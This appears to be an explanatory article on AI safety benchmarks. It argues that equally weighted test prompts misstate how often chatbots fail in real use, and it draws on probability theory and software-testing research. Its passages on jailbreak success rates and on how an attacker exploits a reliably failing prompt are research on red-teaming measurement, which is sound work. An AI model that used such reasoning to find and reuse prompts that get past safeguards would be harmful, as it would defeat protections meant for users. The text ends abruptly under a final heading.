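# Equally weighted test prompts and the failure rates of AI systems in real use

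## What it means to treat test prompts as equally likely

Developers and outside testers measure the safety of chatbots and other AI systems largely with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed collection of prompts, most of them attempts to draw out unwanted behaviour, together with a rule for judging the replies. The usual result is the number of bad replies divided by the number of prompts. In general, this fraction is a good forecast of how often the system will misbehave in real use only if the prompts have about the same relative weight in the test as they do in real use. In most safety benchmarks they don't. The tools for dealing with this mismatch come from probability theory, survey sampling and software engineering, and most of them are much older than chatbots.

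*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark built by the industry nonprofit MLCommons. The benchmark's official test set has 12,000 prompts, 1,000 in each of 12 hazard categories, which range from violent crime and indiscriminate weapons to defamation and specialised advice. A panel of language models marks each reply as violating or nonviolating. If a chatbot gives 240 violating replies, its violation rate is 240 / 12,000, or 2%.

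The division gives every prompt a weight of one in twelve thousand and every hazard a weight of one in twelve. A request for a nerve agent recipe counts as much as a request for investment advice, where the violation is leaving out a disclaimer. Anyone who reads the 2% as "two conversations in a hundred" assumes that the public asks about nerve agents as often as about investments. They also assume that the public never makes ordinary requests, because every prompt in the set imitates a malicious or vulnerable user. Ghosh and colleagues don't make this claim. They distinguish a hazard (a possible source of harm) from a risk (the probability of an event combined with its severity), and they write that their list of hazards was not developed for assessing the risk of actual harm.

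### The classical rule and what it needs

The number of failures divided by the number of prompts has the same form as the oldest definition of probability. In that definition, the list of every outcome an experiment can have is called the sample space. The probability of an event is the number of outcomes in which it happens, called "favourable" even when they are failures, divided by the total number of outcomes. A die has six faces and three of them are even, so the chance of rolling an even number is 3/6.

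Laplace (1902), in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, the English translation of an essay from 1814, makes this rule his first principle. His second principle cautions that the rule assumes the cases are equally possible. If they are not, one has to find the probability of each case and add up the probabilities of the favourable ones. Laplace calls finding these probabilities "one of the most delicate points of the theory of chance".

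He illustrates the point with a mistake by the French mathematician d'Alembert. Someone throws a coin up to twice and wins if heads comes up at least once. D'Alembert listed three cases: heads on the first throw, which ends the game; tails then heads; and tails then tails. Two of the three win, so he put the chance at 2/3. But heads on the first throw has probability 1/2 and the other two cases have 1/4 each, so the right answer is 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. D'Alembert's list covers every possible outcome with no overlaps, but he counted a case that occurs half the time as if it occurred a third of the time.

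With a die, symmetry protects against this mistake. The faces differ only in their markings, which have no effect on how the die lands, and anyone who doubts this can throw it a few thousand times. Where people have no such knowledge, they often fall back on the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities the same probability if no evidence favours one over another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* records the long-standing objection that this extracts information from ignorance. The answer also depends on how the possibilities are listed. If a die's outcomes are listed as "six" and "not six", indifference puts the chance of a six at one half, though the shape of the cube rules out that list.

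No mechanism makes all prompts equally common. The principle of indifference doesn't justify treating them as equally likely either, because it applies only where evidence is absent or evenly balanced. Here there is plenty of evidence, all of it pointing towards very unequal frequencies.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared two well-known sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On a similarity measure based on shared words, the benchmark prompts scored 0.18 against one another and 0.057 against the real queries. A measure based on meaning gave similar scores, 0.19 and 0.055. The comparison covers only ordinary traffic, so the benchmark prompts could still resemble what deliberate attackers send. Kaur knows of no public collection of real attacks large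 enough to check.

### Test distribution, deployment distribution and failure rate in use

Three quantities are enough to state the problem exactly, and Kaur's letters for them are convenient.

- **Q, the test distribution**: the probabilities with which prompts enter a test set, including the weights they get when someone averages the results. In a set of n prompts that all count the same, Q(x) is 1/n for each prompt x in the set and zero for every other prompt anyone could write.
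- **P, the deployment distribution**: the probabilities with which prompts reach the system in real use.
- **h(x), the failure probability of a prompt**: the chance that one sampled response to x is a failure.

The benchmark score estimates the average of h over Q. The failure rate in use is the average of h over P:

score on the test ≈ Σ Q(x) · h(x)

failure rate in use = Σ P(x) · h(x)

The second sum has the form of Laplace's seventh principle, in which the probability of a future event is the sum, over all possible causes, of the probability of the cause times the probability of the event given that cause. Here the causes are prompts. The value of h depends on the system and P depends on the users. The person who built the test chose Q, which does not appear in the second sum.

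h is a probability because language models choose their words partly at random, so one prompt can get a good reply now and a bad one a minute later. Kaur discusses an example from the model card (the developer's published description) of Anthropic's Claude 2. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts, 1,640 responses in all, and reported four prompts on which the model had produced something worse than a fixed refusal. On one of those four the model went wrong in about half of its responses, which puts h near 0.5. Four in 328 is 1.2%, but that is the share of prompts that Anthropic flagged. The average of h over the 328 prompts, which is closer to what a user would meet, can't be recovered from the published counts.

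The first sum alone tells us nothing about the second. Kaur shows this with a system that fails only on prompts in some region A, which is a tiny part of Q but nearly all of P. For example, if A makes up one ten-thousandth of the test distribution and 99% of real use, and the system always fails there, then a test of 500 prompts has a 95% chance of showing no failures, while the system fails 99% of the time in use. Nobody expects a case that bad, but passing a test on Q without failures sets no upper bound on the failure rate under P unless we add an assumption that connects the two distributions, and that assumption has to come from outside the test.

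### Three things people call uniform

"We sampled uniformly" can describe three different procedures, which produce different results. For example, a tax-help chatbot's log might hold 1,000 messages but only three distinct prompts. Users asked for the filing deadline 900 times, about deducting a home office 90 times, and how to hide income 10 times. The tester sorts the prompts into two categories: ordinary questions (the deadline and the home office) and fraud.

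| Prompt | Times in log | h | Equal weight per distinct prompt | Equal numbers per category | Uniform draw from the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filing deadline | 900 | 1% | 1/3 | 1/4 | 0.90 |
| Home office | 90 | 5% | 1/3 | 1/4 | 0.09 |
| Hiding income | 10 | 40% | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0.01 |
| **Average failure rate** | | | **15.3%** | **21.5%** | **1.75%** |

Only the draw from the log reproduces P. Picking log entries with equal probability sounds like equal weighting, but the equality is between *interactions*. The deadline question fills 900 entries, so it comes up 90% of the time without anyone having assigned it a weight. (This assumes the log is complete, and it gives P for the period the log covers.)

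Removing duplicates from the log before sampling, a common cleaning step, gives each distinct prompt equal weight and raises the estimate from 1.75% to 15.3%. Users seldom repeat each other letter for letter, so deleting exact copies from a log of long messages may distort the estimate only slightly. Deleting near-copies, which engineers often do to get a more varied test set, distorts it far more.

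The two middle columns also differ on real benchmarks. HarmBench is one of the components of HELM Safety, a public set of safety evaluations. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), a statistical audit of HELM Safety, divides the HarmBench items into 199 direct harmful requests, 99 requests inside a longer scenario and 100 requests for copyrighted text. If a model failed every copyright item and no others, its failure rate would be 25.1% with each prompt weighted equally and 33.3% with each category weighted equally. Neither calculation takes into account how often users ask for copyrighted text.

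### The score depends on where the category lines fall

Another problem with averaging over categories is that the score depends on how finely each category is divided. Suppose a system fails on 10% of prompts in one category and 0% in another, for an average of 5%. If the first category is split into three narrower ones and the system fails on 10% of prompts in each, the average rises to 7.5%, although the system hasn't changed. Splitting the second category into three instead would lower the average to 2.5%. Enough splitting can bring the score as close to 0% or 10% as one likes.

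None of these changes affects the failure rate in use. If the first category makes up 2% of traffic and the second 98%, the rate is 0.02 × 10% = 0.2%. If the first category is split into three, the parts together still make up 2% of traffic, so the rate is still 0.2%.

Philosophers know this as a defect of the principle of indifference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Terrence Fine's observation that someone truly ignorant about a set of alternatives is just as ignorant about their subdivisions, yet the principle gives different probabilities depending on which list one applies it to. The entry's example uses a continuous quantity instead of categories. A factory makes cubes with sides of up to one foot, and we want the chance that a cube's side is under half a foot. The chance is 1/2 if we spread the probability evenly over side length, 1/4 if we spread it over the area of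 a face, and 1/8 if we spread it over volume.

Safety tests divide their prompts into very different numbers of categories. *SORRY-Bench* (2024) has 44 categories with ten prompts in each, and *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024) has 314. *SafetyFlow* (2025) sorts 23,446 prompts at three levels, into 7 dimensions, 51 categories and 265 subcategories. The same replies can get three different scores depending on which level is weighted equally, and a fourth if every prompt counts equally. For example, the information safety dimension holds 2,362 prompts, so it gets 10% of the weight when prompts count equally and 14% when the seven dimensions do.

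AILuminate, for example, has a single category for specialised advice, which covers elections, finance, health and law. Suppose a chatbot fails on 12% of the prompts in each of these four subjects and on 1% in each of the other eleven categories. Its average failure rate is 1.9%. The working group could reasonably have made the four subjects separate categories with 1,000 prompts each, and the same chatbot would then average 3.9%.

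### Why test builders use equal weights anyway

One reason to weight test prompts equally is that the arithmetic is simple. Anyone with the list of verdicts can recompute the score, and there is no table of weights to argue over. That matters for a public benchmark whose results companies will dispute.

Coverage is probably the better reason for using equal numbers per category. If one message in 100,000 asks about chemical weapons, a sample of 12,000 messages from the log will contain 0.12 of them on average, so usually none. A tester who wants to know how the system handles such requests has to add them deliberately. With 1,000 prompts per hazard, Ghosh and colleagues can report a separate result for each one, and they point out that different deployments may have different hazard profiles. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes a real tension between mirroring how people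 actually write, including vague intent and messy phrasing, and covering the whole evaluation grid with enough high-risk prompts to support statistical findings. Equal numbers per category serve the second aim, but it is a mistake to average across the grid and call the result a rate of failure in use.

Academic groups and standards bodies also mostly lack access to usage logs, which companies hold for their own products. Even with every log, a general benchmark would have no single distribution P to match, since a tax helper and a companion app receive different messages. Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) make this point about benchmarks of ability in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*. They write that equal weights assume the prompts are representative samples of a target distribution, which is usually not well defined for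 language models. When they replaced the equal weights with 100,000 random sets of weights, a model's score could move by up to 10% on three of the four benchmarks they tried, and by up to 3% on the fourth. These figures are evidence that scores are sensitive to weighting, but they don't estimate the error for any actual product, because the random weights weren't based on real usage.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, prove a result close to the claim that equal weights are the neutral choice when nothing is known about P. They place test questions on a scale from easy to hard and compare two models whose average difference across the scale is known, but not where on the scale that difference lies. Under any uneven weighting, the difference might lie mostly where the weights are small, which would shrink the measured gap. Only an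 even spread over the scale always returns the true average. They defend it as a default when prior information is missing and say that it is not optimal everywhere.

Spreading questions evenly over difficulty also differs from counting each question once. Across 25 popular benchmarks, in fields such as mathematics, coding and medicine, Sun and colleagues found 10 whose questions lay, on average, at least a tenth of the full scale away from an even spread. The theorem also takes the difficulty scale as given, and stretching one end of the scale changes which spread counts as even, as with the cubes. For safety prompts, the condition of having no prior information is hard to meet anyway. A tester who knows only that far more people ask about tax deadlines than about nerve agents already knows something about P, and equal weights ignore that information.

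## Deciding what the measured rate is meant to show

Whether equal weights are a mistake depends on what the tester wants to claim. A company about to release a tax chatbot wants to know how often it will mislead customers. A buyer choosing between two chatbots only needs to know which one is worse. A security team wants to know whether anyone can get a nerve agent recipe from a chatbot. The table lists five claims that people base on safety tests. As before, h is the chance that a prompt gets a bad reply, and P is the distribution of prompts in real use.

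| Claim | Quantity behind it | Prompts it needs | Are equal weights enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the system fails in use | Average of h over P | A random sample of real interactions, or other prompts with weights that correct for the difference | No |
| Which of two models fails less | Difference between two averages over P | The same prompts for both models, weighted as in use | Only if one model does better in every category |
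| Whether a failure can occur | Whether h is above zero anywhere | Prompts aimed at suspected weak spots and spread over all hazards | Yes |
| How the system holds up against an attacker | The largest h among prompts the attacker can find | A search that adapts to the system's replies | No, and neither is any other average |
| How much harm to expect | Average over P of h times severity | As for the failure rate in use, plus a severity for each failure | No |

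Equal weights are easiest to defend for the third claim. A single recipe proves that a chatbot can give out recipes, no matter how the tester got the prompt, and spreading the prompts evenly across the hazards is a sensible way to avoid overlooking one. If no prompt draws a recipe, the chatbot may still be able to produce one. There is no basis for treating the failure rate on evenly spread prompts as an estimate of the failure rate in use.

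### Comparing two models

Comparing two models on the same prompts does not remove the weighting problem, but it does make the comparison more precise. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026), a paper on detecting whether an optimised version of a model has lost accuracy, likens this to before-and-after tests on the same patients. The two estimates are not independent, so the variance of their difference is not just the sum of their variances.

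For example, suppose model A fails on 50 of 1,000 prompts and model B on 40, with 35 failures in common. If each model had answered a separate set of prompts, the one-point difference would have a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of 0.93 points, so it could easily be luck. But both models answered the same prompts, and their results differ on only 20, where A fails on 15 and B on the other 5. Accounting for this reduces the standard error to 0.45 points, which makes luck a much less likely explanation.

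That settles which model fails less on prompts weighted like the test. In real use the order can be the other way round. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, took published refusal rates on AIR-Bench 2024 and multiplied each category's failure rate by the category's share of queries in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Here are their inputs for two models from 2024, counting every reply that isn't a refusal as a failure:

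| Category | Share of WildChat queries | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.05% | 2.2% | 10.0% |
| Hate and toxicity | 0.14% | 9.0% | 17.8% |
| Sexual content | 5.93% | 31.2% | 19.8% |
| Violence and extremism | 0.79% | 17.2% | 20.7% |
| **Average with equal weights** | | **14.9%** | **17.1%** |
| **Failures as a share of all queries** | | **2.0%** | **1.4%** |

Claude 3 Opus does better in three of the four categories and on the equally weighted average. It does worse on the last line because sexual content, the one category where Llama refuses more, is by far the most common of the four.

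Yu and colleagues write that their reweighting preserves the ranking of models. This is true within a category, where both models' rates are multiplied by the same number, but not of the total, which they don't calculate. The 2.0% and 1.4% are uncertain because they assume that real messages about sex draw bad replies as often as AIR-Bench's prompts, which ask for things a model should refuse. But the reversal doesn't depend on those exact figures, since it can happen whenever neither model is better in every category.

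### The average and the worst case

An attacker who finds one prompt that works can send it as often as they like, so their chance of success depends on the largest h among the prompts they can find, rather than the average h of prompts drawn at random. One of Claude 2's 328 test prompts, mentioned earlier, drew bad replies about half the time. It adds only about 0.15 percentage points to the average failure rate for the set, but an attacker who knows the prompt and tries it five times has about a 97% chance of getting at least one bad reply.

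Benchmarks of attacks usually report an "attack success rate", which is another average, though it sounds like a measure of the worst case. On HarmBench, copyright requests wrapped in known jailbreaks (wordings that get a model past its safeguards) succeeded against GPT-4 Turbo about 0.6% of the time. Yu and colleagues point out that this is a failure probability conditional on one particular collection of adversarial prompts. Suppose a benchmark has 200 jailbreaks, of which one always works and the other 199 never do. The success rate is 0.5%, yet an attacker who tries all 200 will always succeed. To measure the worst case, it would be more useful to report the share of harmful requests for which *at least one* jailbreak worked. Even that figure covers only the jailbreaks on the list, and a cleverer attacker may find one that isn't on it.

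### Debug testing and operational testing

Software engineers debated the purpose of testing long before chatbots. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) distinguish two approaches in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*. In *debug testing*, the tester looks for faults, either by trying inputs that seem likely to cause trouble or by testing every part of the program. In *operational testing*, the tester draws inputs with the probabilities they have in real use and waits for failures. This requires an operational profile, which is a list of the system's uses with the frequency of each.

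In these terms, nearly every safety benchmark is a debug test. A benchmark with 1,000 prompts for each of 12 hazards matches what Frankl and colleagues call debug testing with subdomains, in which testers divide the possible inputs into groups and run a set number of tests in each.

Only operational testing yields an estimate of the failure rate in use as a by-product. But developers also test to find faults they can fix, and it isn't obvious which testing method leaves the better product. Earlier studies had mostly compared methods by their chance of finding at least one failure. Frankl and colleagues compare them by *delivered reliability*, which is how rarely the program fails in use after the developer has fixed everything the tests found.

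Their model avoids the word "fault", because programmers can repair the same misbehaviour in many ways and may disagree about what was wrong. It uses *failure regions* instead. A failure region is a set of inputs on which the program fails and which a single fix would put right. Each region i has two probabilities:

- **uᵢ**, the chance that an input from real use falls in the region (its total probability under P)
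- **dᵢ**, the chance that a test input falls in it (its total probability under the test distribution Q)

If at least one of T tests lands in the region, the developer fixes it and it contributes nothing more. The chance that all T tests miss is (1 − dᵢ)ᵀ, and in that case the region goes on causing failures at the rate uᵢ. Adding up the regions gives

expected failure rate after testing and fixing = Σ uᵢ · (1 − dᵢ)ᵀ

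For operational testing, dᵢ equals uᵢ, so with a single region, debug testing is better whenever d is greater than u. If debug tests cost more to write, the budget buys fewer of them. For small probabilities, debug testing is then better when d times the number of debug tests is greater than u times the number of operational tests.

The model also makes the argument for equal numbers per category exact. Suppose n groups of inputs get T/n tests each, and the only failure region lies inside group k. If the tests within the group resemble what users send there, equal allocation hits the region 1/(n · P(k)) times as often as operational testing, where P(k) is the group's share of real use. So equal allocation is better at finding failures in groups that get less than 1/n of the traffic, and worse in groups that get more. With 12 groups, one per hazard, and a group k that receives one message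 in 100,000, equal allocation hits the failure region more than 8,000 times as often.

### Finding more failures and leaving a worse system

Problems arise when a system has several failure regions of different sizes. Suppose a chatbot has two. It misbehaves on some messages written in cipher, which make up one message in 100,000, and it gives a wrong answer to a question that makes up 2% of messages. A debug tester with 100 tests spends 50 on cipher messages, half of which fail, and 50 on everything else. An operational tester draws all 100 tests from real use.

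The debug tester is practically certain to find a failure, while the operational tester has an 87% chance. But after the fixes, the debug tester's chatbot fails on 0.73% of messages on average, compared with 0.27% for the operational tester's. This is because the debug tester reliably fixed a rare failure but had half as many chances to catch the more common one. Frankl and colleagues call the extreme version of this the "debugger's nightmare", where debugging keeps appearing to succeed but does no good.

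An example of the opposite case is just as easy to construct. Suppose one of 20 groups of inputs receives one in 10,000 messages in real use, and the system fails only on a tenth of that group's inputs. If 400 tests are divided equally among the groups, that group gets 20 tests, which have an 88% chance of including at least one failure. A random sample of 400 messages from real use has a 0.4% chance.

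Frankl and colleagues also construct a program where debug testing finds fewer failures but leaves a lower expected failure rate. The program has one region with a rate of 1 in 1,000, which debug tests hit easily, and 19 regions with rates of 1 in 10,000, which they almost never hit. After 400 tests, operational testing is more likely to have found a failure (69% against 64%), but the debug-tested program has a slightly lower expected failure rate (0.226% against 0.250%). The expected rates are equal after about 1,318 tests, and by 10,000 tests operational testing has reduced the rate to 0.07%, compared with 0.19% for debug testing. Frankl and colleagues admit that the example looks contrived, and they think the debug tester is more likely to be misled by counting failures.

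Another of their examples shows how good a debug tester's intuition has to be. One failure region has a rate of 1% and five have rates of 0.1% each, for a total of 1.5%. The developer wants to get down to 1%, which means fixing either the big region or all five small ones. Each tester gets six tests. A debug tester who runs one test in each region's neighbourhood, and hits each small region half the time, has a 97% chance of finding at least one failure, compared with 9% for the operational tester. But the debug tester reaches the target only 4.1% of the time, compared with 5.8% for the operational tester, and would have to hit every small region without fail to reach it every time.

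All these figures treat the failure regions as known, but a developer doesn't know which faults a program has. Pizza and Strigini (1998) add this uncertainty in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Testing Methods in Improving Programs*. In their main example, each program may contain any of ten large failure regions, each present with probability 10%, and any of twenty small ones, each with probability 90%. A large region causes a hundred times as many failures in use as a small one, but a debug test is as likely to hit a given small region as a given large one. The first debug test is slightly more likely than the first operational test to hit a failure (0.256% against 0.236%), but the operational test reduces the expected failure rate about twelve times as much.

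On average, debug testing matches operational testing at 16,384 tests and does better with more. At 16,384 tests, though, about 10% of the debug-tested programs still have a large failure region, compared with practically none of the operationally tested ones. This matters to a developer with only one product, which could be among that 10% even though the averages are equal.

Both papers assume that every fix removes one region and breaks nothing else, that the tester recognises every failure, and that a program fails on a given input either always or never. None of these assumptions holds for a chatbot, where further training can change replies to unrelated prompts and h is often between zero and one. The crossover points therefore don't apply to chatbots. But a count of failures found is still a poor guide to the failures that remain, unless someone also asks how often users would run into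 each one.

### The dispute over Cleanroom

The most thorough attempt to do without debug testing came from IBM. *Cleanroom Software Engineering* (Mills, Dyer and Linger, 1987) describes a process in which teams check by mathematical argument that each piece of the design meets its specification, and programmers don't debug their code before system testing. Testers then run the software on scenarios drawn from a probability distribution of its use and certify an average time between failures.

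The best evidence in their article is about faults in general. Adams collected failure data at IBM over many years and found that individual faults in the company's stable products caused failures at rates ranging from once in 18 months to less than once in 5,000 years. More than half would each cause a failure less than once in 1,500 years. As a result, a programmer could remove over 60% of the errors and reduce the failure rate by less than 3%. This example of the debugger's nightmare in real products is a strong argument against judging software by the number of bugs found.

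Cleanroom's results are a weaker case for giving up debug testing. Mills and colleagues report that Cleanroom teams found over 90% of defects before first running the program, compared with a customary 60%, and that student teams in a controlled experiment at the University of Maryland did better with Cleanroom than with interactive debugging. But Cleanroom changes the specification, the design and the testing all at once, so we can't tell from these results how much dropping debug testing contributed.

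The software testing author Boris Beizer was Cleanroom's fiercest critic. Frankl and colleagues quote his charge that it leads to "false confidence". In *Cleanroom process model*, Beizer (1997) agrees with much of the method but objects to its advocates' attack on every form of testing except their own. He thinks the attack on unit testing (testing each small part of a program separately) has promoted "dangerous malpractice". He observes that after more than 20 years of advocacy the method had not entered the mainstream, unlike formal inspections and structured programming. *Counterclaims*, a University of Washington course slide on Beizer's critique, adds two objections to the statistics: why trust reliability models so much, and where would a good model of real use come from?

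Those last two seem the most serious. Every fix creates a slightly different program, and testers have time for only a few tests on each version. Cleanroom therefore estimates the average time between failures after c changes as M · Rᶜ, where M is the starting average and R is the factor by which each change multiplies it. If M is 10 hours and R is 1.2, the average reaches 62 hours after ten changes. But Mills and colleagues concede that nobody can know whether M and R are right, and they propose that buyer and seller treat the formula as part of the contract. A certificate on those terms could well create false confidence, as could one based on a wrong guess about real use.

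Frankl and colleagues judged in 1998 that neither side had proved its case, and that the evidence linking the amount of debug testing to software quality was preliminary at best. They thought debug testing was the only hope of improving a program whose remaining failures are extremely rare, since operational testing would hardly ever trigger one. But debug testing can't show that the program has improved.

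The Cleanroom position would be hard to defend for AI systems. Cleanroom replaced debugging with mathematical verification, but chatbot developers have nothing comparable, because nobody can write a complete specification of a good reply. If developers stopped hunting for failures, nothing else would catch the rare and dangerous ones. They need both kinds of test, and they need to keep the results separate.

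### Accuracy on a benchmark and accuracy beyond it

Even someone who only wants to describe performance on a benchmark has to choose between two kinds of accuracy. *Benchmark accuracy* is performance on the fixed set of questions, and *generalized accuracy* is performance on all the potential questions similar to those in the set. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), report AI 800-3 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes this distinction.

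Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy have different margins of error. If a model always answers the same 50 of a benchmark's 100 questions correctly and the other 50 incorrectly, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 50%, and rerunning the test would give the same result. But if the questions are a sample from a larger pool, another 100 might well have included more easy ones, so the estimate of generalized accuracy has a standard error of 5 percentage points. The usual formula, the standard deviation of the question scores divided by the square root of the number of questions, gives 5 points in both cases. According to NIST's *New Report*, the agency's summary of the publication, this margin is valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy.

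Keller and colleagues recommend a generalized linear mixed model, a standard tool in other fields. In its simplest form it looks like this:

log( p / (1 − p) ) = ability of the language model + easiness of the question

Here p is the chance of a correct answer, and the statistical model treats the easiness of each question as a random draw from a bell curve. Fitting it to all the language models' answers at once gives an estimate for each language model and each question. The method was tried on 22 language models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (very hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning puzzles) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in many languages). The estimates of generalized accuracy were close to the plain averages and often had narrower margins of error, but they required more assumptions about the questions. Some pairs of language models differed significantly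 in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so a claim that one is better can depend on which kind of accuracy the tester means.

The method also separates differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. A group of models averaged roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about reading small tables and the other about spotting logical fallacies. The models were more consistent on each table question, but the table questions differed more from one another. This distinction also matters in safety testing, where a 5% failure rate could mean that one prompt in twenty always fails or that every prompt fails one time in twenty. An attacker would much prefer the first case, because they could keep reusing a prompt that always fails once they found it.

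The larger pool of questions that "generalized" refers to consists of questions like those in the benchmark, not the questions people ask in real use. If a benchmark has as many prompts about nerve agents as about investments, so does the imaginary pool behind it. In the terms of the previous section, generalized accuracy is an average over a broader Q. The margin of error covers the chance involved in drawing these particular prompts from Q, but not the gap between Q and P. Writing ten times as many prompts in the same way would shrink the margin to about a third without changing the gap.

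### Severity times likelihood

A failure rate doesn't measure how much damage each failure does. Frankl and colleagues say in a footnote that they ignore the consequences of failures and that one could apply their results to each level of severity separately. Yu and colleagues want safety benchmarks to report risk as engineers do, as severity times likelihood. Of the 210 safety benchmarks they reviewed, 166 rely mainly or entirely on the share of replies that pass or fail. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels.

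To show how it might work, they estimate what copyright violations would cost a medium-sized chatbot company in a year, rounding everything to powers of ten or half-powers. The estimate multiplies five numbers:

- the failure rate on copyright requests that use a jailbreak, about 1 in 100 (from HarmBench's 0.6%)
- the share of queries that contain a jailbreak, about 1 in 100 (from WildChat)
- the chance that an infringement ends in a payment, about 1 in 1,000 (from 3,944 US copyright lawsuits a year against some two million takedown notices)
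- the number of queries, about 3.65 million a year (1,000 daily users with ten queries each)
- the damages in a typical case, about $31,600 (from 202 American awards)

Multiplying these figures gives about $10,000 a year. Yu and colleagues offer this result as an illustration of the method and acknowledge, for instance, that most jailbreaks have nothing to do with copyright.

The last step contains a mistake that matters more than the rounding. The $31,600 is the middle of the awards on a logarithmic scale, but an expected loss requires the ordinary average, which a few huge awards pull upwards. By their figures, awards two standard deviations from the middle are $345 and $2.9 million. If the awards follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, their average is about thirteen times the middle value, and the expected cost rises from about $10,000 to over $100,000. Most serious harms probably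 follow the same pattern of many small cases and a few enormous ones, so the "typical" severity is usually the wrong number to multiply by.

The severity scale in this example is also the company's own, since it measures harm by the money the company pays out. An author whose book the chatbot reproduces but who doesn't sue adds nothing to the total, and on these numbers that is 999 authors in 1,000. A scale drawn up by authors would give a very different total for the same failures. Yu and colleagues cite research in which demographic groups systematically disagreed about how harmful the same scenario was, and argue that benchmark builders should treat such disagreement as information.

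Rating severity from 1 to 5 avoids putting a price on harm, but multiplying that rating by likelihood may then be meaningless. Suppose model A fails on 1% of interactions, always at level 5, and model B fails on 3%, always at level 2. Multiplying gives 0.05 for A and 0.06 for B, so A looks safer. But if each level is ten times as bad as the one below, A is more than 300 times worse than B. Few benchmarks that report severity times likelihood specify how much worse each level is than the one below, though the product can't be interpreted without that information.

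The likelihood of a dangerous request is often more uncertain than h. If such requests might make up anything from one message in a million to one in a thousand, the expected harm is uncertain by a factor of a thousand, even if h is measured precisely. Yu and colleagues suggest treating benchmark failure rates as lower bounds on the risk in deployment and adding a safety margin. This is wrong for failures per interaction, as their own figures show. Claude 3 Opus's 31.2% failure rate on sexual content becomes 1.85% of all queries after they multiply by how common such queries are. Benchmark rates could still be lower bounds on the failure rate *within* a hazardous category, if real users or attackers write more inventive prompts than those in the benchmark.

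A tester who doesn't know how often a type of question comes up can still calculate how common it would have to be to matter. Suppose 9% of messages to the tax chatbot are about home offices, the chatbot gets 5% of those wrong, and each wrong answer costs the customer $100 on average. That is 45 cents of harm per message the chatbot receives. Suppose it also gives bad advice on 40% of questions about hiding income, and each failure might cost the customer $50,000 in penalties. These failures would do as much total harm as the home office errors if one message in 44,000 asked about hiding income. The tester then only has to find out whether such questions are more common than that, which is far easier than estimating their exact frequency.

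This works less well for deliberate attacks, because their likelihood depends on how well they work. Hardly anyone sends a particular jailbreak before somebody discovers it succeeds, and thousands may send it the week after. Last month's log is a poor guide to that week's frequency. It is therefore safer to publish the failure probability and the severity separately than to multiply them by a frequency the attackers control.

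## Calculating how far an equally weighted rate can be off

The gap between a test score and the failure rate in use follows from a short formula. It needs one more quantity, the weight w, which is how many times more common a prompt is in use than in the test:

w(x) = P(x) / Q(x)

A prompt with weight 3 is three times as common among users as in the test, and one with weight 0.01 is a hundredth as common. The weights always average 1 over the test distribution, because Q(x)w(x) = P(x) and the values of P add up to 1.

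For the same reason, the failure rate in use is the average of w times h over the test:

failure rate in use = Σ P(x) · h(x) = Σ Q(x) · w(x) · h(x)

The test score is the average of h alone. Since w averages 1, the score also equals the average of w times the average of h. The difference between the two rates is therefore the average of a product minus the product of the averages, which is the definition of a covariance:

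failure rate in use − score on the test = Cov(w, h), taken over Q

The covariance is positive if the system fails more on prompts the test underrepresents, and negative if it fails more on prompts the test overrepresents. Equal weights give the right answer exactly when frequency of use and failure are uncorrelated. That is certain if the test mirrors real use, so that every weight is 1, or if the system fails equally often on every prompt, and otherwise happens only by chance.

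The formula also works for whole categories, with P as each category's share of use, Q as its share of the test, and h as its average failure rate. This assumes that test prompts in a category cause failures as often as users' messages do, and that the test covers every category in use. If the test leaves out a kind of message, Q is zero there and no weighting can correct for the omission.

### Errors in both directions

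Suppose users' messages fall into five categories of very unequal size, and a tester writes the same number of prompts for each. Each category then makes up 20% of the test, and its weight is its share of use divided by 20%. The table shows two systems that fail in different categories.

| Category | Share of use | Weight | System X fails | System Y fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 4.5 | 0.01% | 2% |
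| B | 6% | 0.3 | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| C | 3% | 0.15 | 1% | 0% |
| D | 0.9% | 0.045 | 5% | 0% |
| E | 0.1% | 0.005 | 20% | 0% |
| **Equal average** | | | **5.2%** | **0.5%** |
| **Failure rate in use** | | | **0.11%** | **1.83%** |

The equally weighted average overstates X's failure rate by a factor of about 47 and understates Y's by a factor of nearly four. Y's users encounter failures about 17 times as often as X's users do, although the equally weighted averages make Y look ten times safer.

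An equally weighted rate can be far off even when weight and failure aren't strongly correlated. Their correlation is only −0.38 for X, compared with 0.98 for Y. X's error is very large relative to its failure rate in use because that rate is so small that even a moderate covariance far exceeds it.

The equally weighted score can understate the failure rate in use only by a limited factor. No category here has a weight above 4.5, so the rate in use can't be more than 4.5 times the score. With k equally tested categories, no weight can exceed k, even if one category receives all the traffic. The score can overstate the rate by any factor, because a category can be arbitrarily rare. The smallest weight in the table is 0.005, so here the score could be up to 200 times the rate in use.

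### The same error in published figures

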